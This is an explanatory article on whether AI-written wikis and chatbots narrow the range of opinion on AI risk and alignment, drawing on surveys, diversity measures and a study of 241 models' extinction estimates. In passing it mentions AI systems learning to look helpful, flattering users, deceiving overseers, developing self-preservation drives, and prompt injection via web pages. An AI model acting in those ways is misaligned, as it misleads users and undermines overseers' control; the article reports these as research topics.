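# AI-written reference works on AI risk and the range of opinion about alignment

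## What does it mean for AI-written references to narrow opinion?

An AI-written reference work is a wiki, encyclopedia, explainer or standing summary written mostly by a language model, whoever commissions or checks it. Some of these works cover the dangers of AI itself. Informed people disagree about how large those dangers are, which come first and what to do about them. The worry is that readers who once found this disagreement in many papers and arguments will now find it in a few AI-written summaries, and that the range of views in circulation will shrink.

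### Language models, alignment and reference works

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, and repeats. Developers train it in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining as the stage in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. In post-training, developers then shape the model's behaviour by training it on selected examples and rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Many developers now add a stage between these two, called midtraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialized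 material, such as code or mathematics, with general text. A finished model can write from what it absorbed in training or use retrieval, which means searching for documents and writing from those.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good. People disagree about which of these it should be. Alignment would fail, for example, if a system trained to win human approval learned to look helpful instead of being helpful. AI risk is broader and includes criminal misuse, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Some researchers estimate the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, which is called an extinction estimate or "p(doom)". The evidence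 does not settle these estimates. Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers to prepare for loss of control even though its likelihood, nature and timing remain uncertain.

A reference work on AI risk and alignment probably has more influence than a single essay. Readers discount an essay as one person's case, but they tend to consult an encyclopedia to learn what is known, often before they have formed a view. Journalists, students and other reference writers then reuse its framing. AI authorship may increase this influence through automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output without enough scrutiny. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, people corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. The participants were labelling data, which is very different from reading about alignment. The argument that reference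 works have special influence is also based more on how people use them than on any measurement.

### Four meanings of narrowing

People who say that AI narrows opinion may mean that a single article contains too few views, that every article contains the same views, that readers' opinions move closer together, or that minority views become hard to find. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

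For a single article, the natural measure of narrowness is coverage, which Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) define in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* for questions with more than one valid answer. Coverage is the portion of all valid answers that a system provides. It counts as narrow when the number of valid answers provided falls below a threshold that depends on the setting and on what users need. Kirsten et al. asked models to write about a famous physicist and used Wikipedia's list of physicists as the set of valid answers. Across 100 attempts, the models named about 6% of the list, most often Einstein.

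Nobody can draw up such a list for alignment, because people disagree about which answers are valid. The workable substitute is to list the distinct positions or arguments that people hold, and measure coverage as the share of these that a text contains. Somebody still has to decide when two positions are really the same, and whether a view with three adherents belongs on the list.

Representing every camp does not guarantee good coverage either. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish group diversity (who appears) from epistemic diversity (what content appears). An article on AI risk could quote one pessimist, one optimist and one critic of the whole debate at equal length and still leave out most of what each camp argues.

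Even if each AI-written article is fair, the articles together can leave out much of the range of opinion. Suppose that people hold twenty distinct positions on whether developers will solve alignment in time. A model writes an article with a fair paragraph on each of five: that current methods will fail on more capable systems, that steady trial and correction will be enough, that alignment is ordinary engineering, that human misuse is the larger danger, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Readers would probably find the article impartial. But if a hundred websites request an article on the same question, each receives the same five positions in different words. A hundred partisan essays by people, five defending each position, would cover all twenty.

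| | Positions in one text | Positions across 100 texts | Coverage across 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| Partisan essays | 1 | 20 | 100% |

Someone who reads only one text is better off with the AI-written article, but someone who reads widely is much better off with the essays. A reviewer who checked the hundred articles one at a time for balance would pass them all without noticing that fifteen positions were missing. This is homogenization, a fall in the variety of claims, arguments or opinions across many texts or people.

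Rewording hides the loss, so a useful measure has to ignore it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, define epistemic diversity as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of model outputs. They split each text into single claims and group the claims that imply one another, so that a paraphrase adds nothing. Then they compute

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that falls in group i. The result works as an effective number of different claims. Applied to the invented article, with each position taking a fifth of the space, it gives exactly 5. If one position took 80% of the space and the other four 5% each, D would drop to about 2.2, although the article would still name all five and its coverage would not change. (Wright and colleagues also use the word "coverage", but for a statistical estimate of how completely a sample captures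 the claims that a source would produce.) Kirsten and colleagues include explanations and ways of reasoning in epistemic diversity as well as facts. The broader sense suits alignment, where two people can give the same extinction estimate for incompatible reasons.

The third meaning is a narrowing of what people believe, and counting the claims in texts cannot establish it. Readers of the five-position article might all settle on whichever position comes first, or they might divide among the five according to temperament. The only way to tell which happens is to compare what people believe with and without the text.

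A minority view can stay in print and still become hard for readers to find. Wright and colleagues take the term knowledge collapse from the researcher Andrew Peterson, who uses it for a state in which people reach human knowledge only through "a partial and increasingly narrow subset of views". Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which a model gives under ordinary prompting, from latent diversity, which an investigator can extract by asking repeatedly while ruling out every earlier answer. In their tests, the ratio of accessible to latent diversity fell as low as 0.01. A model may therefore be able to produce an unusual argument about alignment that hardly any reader will see, because a reader would have to know that something was missing before asking for it. The tests used professions and mathematical proofs, so the size of any such gap on alignment is unknown.

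### Diversity, accuracy and agreement

Extra variety has no value when the extra items are false. An encyclopedia loses nothing by dropping the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction, because some do. Kirsten and colleagues therefore count only valid answers. This restriction matters because when they pressed models for more and more names, 71% of the names from one model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid. Accurate answers can also lack variety. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the models, asked ten times for a proof, gave a correct version of Euclid's every time.

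Much of the alignment debate fits neither case. An editor can check whether a laboratory published a given result, but not whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 50%, and so has no grounds for deleting either figure as an error. When a reference work loses variety here, it leaves out views that could be correct, and checking it for accuracy will not reveal the omission.

A narrowing of opinion is not always bad. If ten laboratories separately test a safety technique and it fails every time, people ought to converge on the view that it does not work. If one laboratory ran the test and nine summaries repeated its result, the same apparent agreement would rest on a tenth of the evidence. The difference also matters for individual readers. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "epistemic agency" for a person's ability to form and change beliefs on grounds they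 accept as their own, and warns that people can hand over the belief itself along with the research. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes a similar point about politics. If an AI system produces consensus without human deliberation, people may get the agreement without the learning that makes it valuable.

Kirsten and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who argued in 2010 that a research community that converges too quickly can settle on an inferior theory, and that keeping rival positions alive for a while improves results in the long run. This seems to apply to alignment, since so much of the relevant evidence is still to come. But an argument for a temporary spread of views among researchers doesn't imply that every introductory article should contain all twenty positions. A beginner may learn more from five positions explained well than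 from twenty in a list, and giving every view equal space would make the weakest look stronger than they are. Kirsten and colleagues grant that a standard, concise answer is often the right one. They are concerned about cases where readers are exploring or comparing views, or where the same short selection reaches a whole population.

### The chain of links

The general worry is widely shared. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review with thirty authors, names three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, people handing mental work over to machines, and feedback loops that narrow the material people and AI systems both draw on. The review argues that such loops already drive homogenization and might also lead to fragmentation, with groups drifting apart. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang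 and colleagues, 2026) models people and language models as a single system joined by usage, generation and retraining. Both works are about knowledge in general. For the full worry to come true for reference works on alignment, five things must happen in turn: models write narrowly, people rely on the text, readers' opinions shift, other sources repeat the text, and later models learn it.

Next-word prediction gives a reason to expect narrow writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) points out that it favours probable continuations, which smooths away outliers and reinforces whatever already dominates the training text. Yet the tendency is not fixed. Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of models' claims rose over three years and rose further with retrieval, though it stayed below that of an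 ordinary web search. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, simply asking for several answers at once also produced many more names.

Readers differ in how much they rely on AI-written references. According to Bengio and colleagues, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, but that figure includes people using it for code or homework. A specialist who reads alignment papers as they appear may never open an AI-written explainer, so a narrow one would not affect them directly. An official with one afternoon to prepare for a hearing is more likely to be affected.

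Readers who do rely on the text may not change their minds, because some already hold firm views. For readers with almost no views, whether the text narrows opinion depends on what they would have read otherwise. A person who has heard only that AI will kill everyone comes away from the five-position article with a wider view than before, even though the article covers a quarter of the debate.

If other sources repeated one narrow article, the wider literature would become narrow too. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a version of this without people, in which an AI system reports the news and other AI systems take in the report and spread it. Editors can stop this repetition by consulting original documents or refusing machine-written sources.

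The last link is training data. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, a mediator and a receiver of information. A later model would be a receiver when it trains on what an earlier one wrote. Developers do filter the data they collect and remove duplicates, which should eliminate exact copies of an article, but a hundred paraphrases of the same five positions are harder to catch.

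All five links in this chain are less likely to hold together than any one is to hold alone. If each held with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Their independence is doubtful, since heavy reliance on AI-written text would probably also mean more copying of it. Some of the harms also need only part of the chain. Minority views become hard to find once models write narrowly and people stop looking elsewhere, even if no one's opinion changes and no later model is trained on the result.

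The same links could also spread a wider range of views. Forethought, a research group, argues that feedback loops could make a society's understanding much better or much worse. Yang and colleagues think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, but that this won't happen by default. An AI-written encyclopedia that contained all twenty positions, with the best argument for each, would reach the same readers and enter the same training data as one that contained five.

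## Which AI-written references on AI risk exist, and who relies on them?

The clearest example of an AI-written reference work on AI risk is the Longterm Wiki, a website written entirely by language models. Ozzie Gooen built it at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit he founded in 2019 to make forecasting and reasoning software for researchers. An older site, AISafety.info, combines articles by volunteers with a chatbot. Both sites deal directly with alignment, while a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong proposed an AI-written encyclopedia on every subject. There seem to be no published readership figures for AI-written references on alignment, so any estimate of their influence has to start from their content and intended readers.

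### The Longterm Wiki

Gooen made the wiki mostly with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets the company's model Claude carry out long computer tasks, such as writing and editing hundreds of files. He described the project as early and experimental, somewhere between an official wiki and a personal interest. It covers longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and focuses on what AI means for that future. It also has pages on organizations and money, including one on Anthropic's investors, so Claude wrote about the people who fund the company that makes it.

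Gooen estimates that a basic page costs $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30, so a thousand basic pages would cost $3,000 to $6,000. Reference works used to depend on finding people willing to write them, but at these prices one person can produce a site that looks like the work of a large editorial team. The cost of checking the pages hasn't fallen as much, because checking still takes someone who knows the subject.

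Gooen called the wiki somewhat opinionated. He wanted it to represent roughly the median view among longtermists and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. If five longtermists estimate the chance of extinction at 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%, the median, or middle estimate, is 10%. The median would also be 10% if all five said 10%, so an article that reports only the median doesn't show whether the group agrees or is deeply divided.

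Arguments have no median because they have no natural order. Nothing lies halfway between the claim that AI systems will learn to deceive their overseers and the claim that criminals will use AI to make weapons. The model has to choose which arguments are typical of longtermists, and an outsider can't repeat that choice as they could a calculation. Nothing in Gooen's description suggests that anyone polled longtermists first. The wiki does declare its slant, which makes it easier to correct for than a hidden one. Longtermists will know what "median longtermist" means, but readers who arrive from a search engine may mistake a page for a neutral summary of expert opinion.

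The wiki also emphasises numerical estimates, models and diagrams. Claude supplies many of the percentages and letter grades, and Gooen warned that any uncited figure might well be the model's guess. This is a serious limitation for extinction estimates. When a researcher says 10%, others can ask why and look up what that researcher said two years earlier. No one is accountable for Claude's 10% in this way, and a second attempt at the same page might have produced 5% or 20%. If the number is copied without Gooen's warning, readers could mistake it for a research finding.

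LongtermWiki's planning pages show a quality score of 44 out of 100 beside the forum LessWrong and 40 beside the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. The scores apparently apply to the wiki's own articles, though a reader could easily think they rate the forum and the database. Such scores are useful for warning readers that an article is weak, but they are a poor guide to coverage if the same model wrote and graded the article. A model that missed an argument while writing will probably miss it again while grading.

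Those planning pages give disagreement a central place. They describe a tool for funders, researchers and policymakers who ask, "Where should the next marginal dollar or researcher-hour go?" The plan divides the work like this:

| Part of the project | Planned share of effort |
|---|---|
| Articles on risks, interventions and models | 30% |
| A graph of key uncertainties and how they depend on one another | 25% |
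| How different assumptions lead to different priorities | 20% |
| Turning vague disagreements into questions that evidence could resolve | 15% |
| Tracking which pages are out of date | 10% |

Nominally, 60% of the effort goes into why people disagree (the second, third and fourth rows). The method centres on "cruxes", uncertainties that would change someone's conclusion if they were settled. Suppose one funder wants to pay for more alignment research and another thinks it's unnecessary. Questioning shows that both expect AI systems to attempt deception, but they disagree only about whether developers would catch it. A page that explains this presents both positions and the evidence that would favour each. An article that reported only the median funder's opinion would omit the two positions, the reason for the disagreement and the evidence that could settle it.

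The graph of cruxes still starts from the question about the next dollar, which assumes that the reader wants to spend money on AI safety and needs to know where. Critics who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms reject this starting point, so the graph may omit their view even if it handles every dispute among longtermists well. The percentages are also only plans, so they don't show how much of the finished site covers disagreement, or how fairly.

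The planning pages list lessons from similar projects, including that a single editorial owner is essential, but the wiki may no longer have one. About seven years after founding QURI, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time employees. He named three tools that QURI would keep running and two that it would close, and the Longterm Wiki was in neither group. Pages about a fast-moving field can stay online and in search results long after people stop correcting them.

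### Volunteer articles and a chatbot

AISafety.info answers common questions about AI risk. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos on the subject, leads the site's volunteer community, and *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* invited more people to help write, edit and program. The site's articles are therefore mostly written by people. Only its chatbot, Stampy, counts as an AI-written reference, because it writes a new answer to each question.

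According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, Stampy searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for passages relevant to the question. A language model then summarizes those passages, and Stampy displays the summary with links to the sources. The site warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and tells readers to check the links when in doubt.

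Views can drop out at each of these steps. The people who curate the collection decide which documents the chatbot can draw on. The search then selects a few passages, and the model may omit some of their content from its answer. Suppose the collection holds 40 documents on whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off, and 4 of them argue it would not. A search that picked 8 documents at random would miss all 4 sceptical ones about 39% of the time. Real searches favour passages that resemble the question, which could make the sceptical documents even easier to miss if they use different vocabulary from the reader, or easier to find if they use the same words.

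Wright and colleagues found that retrieval can also bring a wider range of views into an answer, though they did not study alignment. But a search limited to a curated collection can't find critics whom the curators left out. The curators have a reason to be selective, because an open web search would bring in more errors along with more opinions. When the developers announced the prototype in *AI Safety Chatbot*, they presented careful document selection as one way to maintain the quality of answers.

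According to the same announcement, each generated answer ends with suggested follow-up questions that people have already answered, so readers can move to human-written text without starting a new search. The human answers have a different background colour so that readers can tell them apart from generated ones. The Longterm Wiki has no such distinction because all of its text is generated.

Human authorship doesn't guarantee a wide range of views either. AISafety.info describes its team as people who want the effects of future AI to be beneficial rather than catastrophic, and people who dismiss the possibility of catastrophe are unlikely to volunteer. Any test of whether AI-written references are narrow should therefore compare them with the human-written references people would otherwise use.

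### One public article or many private answers

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The LessWrong proposal *Wikipedia, but written by AIs* offers a public encyclopedia as a solution. Everyone would read the same article, so the model could not adapt it to each reader's opinions. Even if a company instructed its model to lie, the lie would be public and the same for everyone. One article for hundreds of readers would also cost less than hundreds of separate answers. The proposal suggests starting with Wikipedia's list of the thousand most important topics and comparing the results with Wikipedia's articles.

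The argument is a good one against flattery, but relying on a single article reduces variety. If half of a chatbot's users expect AI to cause a catastrophe and half think the idea is silly, a sycophantic chatbot agrees with everyone. Both opinions survive, although neither group learns why the other disagrees. If all of them read one public article instead, each group may meet arguments it would never have asked for. But everyone also misses whatever the article leaves out, and no second version exists that might have included it.

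A comment below the proposal points to a related problem. Language models choose words partly at random, and small changes in the prompt can produce articles that appear to express very different beliefs. A reader who sees one article can't tell that the others were possible. Suppose a model, asked whether alignment research is on track, writes an optimistic article 60% of the time and a pessimistic one 40% of the time. If a thousand people ask it privately, about 600 get the optimistic answer and 400 get the pessimistic one. If an encyclopedia generates the article once, all thousand read the same version. By the measure D that Wright and colleagues use, with each version counted as one claim, the effective number of claims in circulation falls from about 1.96 to 1. An editor could avoid this by generating the article many times and combining the versions, but that would cost more.

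The same commenter doubted that a public text would end flattery, because developers train models partly by rewarding successful outputs, and if training rewarded a model for flattering the average reader's preconceptions, it will do so in an encyclopedia too. The proposal's author replied that the aim was only to prevent cases where a chatbot endorses whatever strange theory its user brings. The author accepted that popular misconceptions might get into the articles and wanted an experiment to find out. Nobody knows whom a model writing about alignment would treat as the average reader, and an article that flattered the general public would probably differ a good deal from one that flattered the people who write about alignment online.

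Another commenter asked whether articles would drift toward whatever the training text repeats most. The example was a false but much-discussed legend that an actor's hanged body is visible in the film *The Wizard of Oz*. Alignment has no equally clear case, because most of the disputed positions can't be shown to be false, but a weaker form of the worry still applies. A few prolific authors can produce far more text about a position than its number of supporters would suggest, and a model that weights positions by volume of text would give that one too much space.

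Uniform rules are another point of dispute. On Wikipedia, thousands of volunteers apply the site's policies unevenly. The proposal lists it as an advantage that operators of an AI-written encyclopedia could write the rules into the prompt once and apply them to every article. A commenter answered that every article would then be bound by that prompt. Both are right, because the prompt would spread a bad rule as widely as a good one. A seemingly harmless instruction to "focus on risks that most experts accept" could remove every minority position on alignment from the encyclopedia in an afternoon.

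One commenter thought that writing new articles from scratch encourages models to make things up, and that they are better suited to adapting existing material for a particular reader. Another suggested translating the French, German and Russian versions of a Wikipedia article into English and asking a model to list the differences. The model would find what an article lacks, and Wikipedia would keep its human authors, citations and moderators. A third predicted that the encyclopedia would be full of falsehoods about living people and would soon face demands to remove them. Such falsehoods would matter for articles on AI risk, which have to report what particular researchers and company leaders believe.

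The author planned for disagreement. Several models from different companies could vote on or veto one another's changes. The main article would state their consensus, and dissenting models' reasons would appear on a separate page. People could comment but not edit. Using models from different companies could expose a bias that one company had built into its model. It would be less likely to reveal an argument that every model overlooks, and only readers who click through would see the dissents. The proposal also leaves open how to handle prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to AI systems in a web page, and propaganda written for models to find.

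A commenter pointed out that FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI for science, had already carried out part of the idea by generating an article for each of 15,616 human protein-coding genes. Genes are much easier to cover in one respect, because biologists agree on the list. About two months after the proposal appeared, Elon Musk announced Grokipedia, a general encyclopedia written by his company's model.

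### Who reads them

The closest thing to a readership figure comes from AISafety.info, whose team counted about 20,000 unique visitors a month in the site's early days. They called that traffic low and expected more after a proper launch. The count includes all visitors, most of whom may have read only the volunteers' articles, and doesn't show how many used the chatbot or how many changed their minds.

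The Longterm Wiki is intended for funders, researchers and policymakers, but its actual readership is not known. A few readers from these groups could matter more than a large general audience. If five people at a foundation read the same page before deciding which alignment projects to support, that page might affect a whole research field even if the site had little traffic. Whether this has happened is unknown.

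Gooen suggested that people use the wiki through another language model, asking it to go through the pages and summarize the parts that interest them. Visitor counts would miss these readers because they never open the site. They also see only the part of the wiki's coverage that the model passes on. If the wiki covers 12 of 20 positions on a question and the model passes on 5 of those 12, the reader gets 25% of the positions instead of 60%. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal went further and imagined every chatbot consulting one AI-written encyclopedia of science as a shared memory, in which case most of its direct readers would be machines.

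Other AI-written references are made for a single reader. *Second Brain*, a tutorial from a neurogenomics group, shows researchers how to have an AI agent compile a folder of documents into a wiki of linked summaries, which the agent then uses to answer questions. QURI's *Workshop* taught a similar method for turning research questions into small textbooks and wikis. Neither focuses on alignment or shows how common the practice is, but a researcher could easily make a private wiki of alignment papers this way. Its range would depend heavily on the documents the researcher chose, so two people using the same model could end up with quite different wikis. The drawback is that no outsider would see the wiki and point out what was missing.

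Surveys of how many researchers or civil servants use AI would not be enough to show who relies on AI-written references, because they would also count people who only use a model to correct their grammar. A survey of reliance would have to ask what people read on a subject, whether they also opened the original sources, and whether an AI-written summary affected a decision.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

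In one incident, AI-generated material got into a government document about AI. South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment, according to the law firm Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. Another law firm, DLA Piper, reported in *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) that at least 10% of the academic sources in the draft's reference list did not exist.

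According to a statement quoted in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the most plausible explanation for the fake sources was that AI-generated citations had got into the draft policy. Malatsi said the failure was more than a technical issue and had damaged the draft's credibility. Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026) reports that he also promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

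Judging by the invented references, someone probably used a language model for at least part of the list, and probably nobody checked the result. This doesn't establish that a model wrote the policy itself or chose its positions. The draft was also about national AI policy in general, so the case shows how AI-generated text can enter government work, but not whether any official has taken a view of alignment from a model.

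Cases like this are discovered because anyone can look up a reference and find that it does not exist. Reliance on a model's choice of arguments is much harder to detect. An official could ask a chatbot for the main risks of advanced AI, build a chapter around each of the five it names, and then find real papers to support every chapter. The model would have shaped that policy far more than a few false citations could, and a check of the references would find nothing wrong. Known incidents come mainly from people who were careless with their sources, so they are a poor guide to how often policymakers rely on AI in this way.

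## Do language models state a narrower range of views on AI risk than people do?

Language models agree with one another about the chance of extinction from AI far more than AI researchers do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models a question taken word for word from a survey of AI researchers, and the models' answers varied about a fifth as much as the researchers' had. Such direct evidence about opinions on AI risk is rare. The result doesn't settle whether AI-written reference works are narrow, because a model that gives one estimate could still write an article that reports many.

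### How far people disagree

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked some of the researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. In Kauk's analysis of the same data, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

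Only 1,321 people answered this version of the question because participants were randomly given one of three versions. Nearly everyone answered the one they received, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey. The second version asked about humans failing to control advanced AI systems, and the third limited the risk to the next 100 years. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to outcomes as bad as extinction. So the wording matters, but many researchers were on each side of 10% with every wording.

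Some critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised its framing and reported the view that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, lost privacy and other problems that AI already causes. Extinction is not researchers' main concern when they can answer in their own words. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a team that read and coded thousands of such answers by hand, and found worries that were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. Grace and colleagues' data don't separate researchers who think the whole subject is a distraction from those who think the danger is real but manageable, because both appear as low numbers.

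Other groups of people give very different figures. Kauk cites a forecasting tournament in which the estimates of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and experts on the subject differed by roughly a factor of ten. At the high end, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, so their mean is a poor guide to public opinion. But it does show how much the "human" answer depends on who is surveyed.

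Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn off any system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 on the claim that we can always turn AI systems off, while safety researchers averaged 1.3. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so much of the dispute is about how large the risks are and how they would arise.

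Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it's equally possible that people who find the arguments silly don't bother to learn them. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. A good explainer would change some experts' minds if the first is right, but would mostly reach people who were already worried if the second is.

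The survey is small. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of them were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. Field also used Claude, a language model, to extract the main objections from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into the statements that respondents rated. If Claude missed an unusual objection, the survey could not show who holds it.

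### Different meanings and separate camps

A spread of estimates understates the disagreement, because people also mean different things by alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings. Under the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task its developers or users want done. Under the second, its use must not create or worsen harmful social trends, such as discrimination or misinformation. Under the third, it must not pursue goals of its own that could end in a takeover.

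These aims can conflict. Suppose a laboratory stops its models from making up facts. That is progress in the first sense, and in the second as well, since the models will spread less misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that the laboratory has made its systems more capable and no safer. If an article reports only that researchers disagree about whether alignment is going well, its readers won't learn that some of those researchers are talking about different problems. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) also points out that even people who want AI to match what humans want may mean human goals, interests, values or stated preferences, which can differ.

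People who hold these different conceptions also tend to work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers into AI safety, which includes work on controlling advanced systems, and AI ethics, which includes work on fairness and present harms. They report that 83.1% of the links between authors are within the same field.

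The 83.1% figure measures co-authorships, not citations, so a safety researcher who regularly reads and cites ethics papers but never writes one with an ethics researcher counts as fully separate. It also seems to leave out everyone who publishes in both fields, who made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, which are consistent with an overall 83.1% only if the calculation covers just the links between specialists. On that reading, when a specialist in safety or ethics writes with another specialist, the co-author is from the same field about five times in six, compared with about half the time if specialists chose one another at random.

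Roytburg and Miller linked researchers who had written papers together, and separately linked papers that shared an author. In the network of papers, 71.2% of the links were between papers in the same camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between camps. The study covers only conference papers. Much writing about alignment appears on forums and in reports, where the division could be wider or narrower.

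*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes one of the camps as an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. The paper examines four areas where it recruits people and develops its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join through a reading group, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the same forums, so that one community shapes both their career and their beliefs. Navaie (2026) draws on this work in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* when discussing the danger of a monoculture. In a pilot study, he also checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent test of its main claim.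 Ten papers are too few for a precise figure, but they suggest that outside checks are not routine.

People in the field share a culture but still disagree. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewers had expected. McLean concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders may think. Human opinion on AI risk was therefore clustered well before language models began to write about it, but it varied a good deal within the clusters.

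### The same question for 241 models

Kauk gave the models Grace and colleagues' first version of the question. He took the models from OpenRouter, a service that offers access to systems from many companies, and ended up with usable answers from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a range that it was 90% confident contained the right figure, the most likely cause, and a short explanation. He asked every question five times and repeated the exercise at each "reasoning" setting a model offered, which controls how much text it generates to work through a problem before answering. (Kauk had help from Claude with the coding, analysis and writing, and checked what it produced.)

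| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the mean) | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The highest estimate among ten randomly chosen researchers would have about a 40% chance of being 70% or more. Among ten models, it would have the same chance of being above roughly 16%.

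The models leave out low estimates as well as high ones, but the standard deviation doesn't show this clearly because it measures differences in percentage points. By that measure 0.5% and 5% are close together, yet the second risk is ten times the first, and a government might reasonably treat them very differently. The top of the models' middle range is only about 4.5 times the bottom, a smaller gap than the tenfold one between the typical superforecaster and the typical expert.

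Newer models agree more closely with one another. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later. The newer models' estimates were not clearly higher or lower. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Wright and colleagues that newer models make more varied claims, because the two studies measured different things. Models could easily come to mention more facts about a subject while settling on the same number.

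Kauk used price as a rough stand-in for capability and found that more expensive models gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest, though the highest price was more than 500 times the lowest. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but the differences between regions as a whole were not statistically significant. Typical estimates therefore stayed near 10% across regions and prices.

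Extra reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, but it raised the top of their 90% ranges. The upper limits were also higher for newer models than for older ones. Each model's range thus reflected more uncertainty, even as the models' best guesses moved closer together. An article that reported a model's whole range would convey more of the actual uncertainty than one that reported only its best guess.

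The models agreed even more about the cause. Kauk offered four: malicious use, competitive pressure between developers or countries, organizational failures, and loss of control over AI systems. Loss of control received 88% of the answers, competitive pressure 10%, organizational failures 1%, and malicious use almost none. By Wright and colleagues' measure D, the effective number of causes is about 1.5 out of four. Nobody asked the surveyed researchers to choose among these causes, so there is no human figure to compare with the 88%. RAI UK's finding that researchers worry about many things isn't a fair comparison, since someone can worry mostly about discrimination and still think that extinction, if it came, would come through loss of control.

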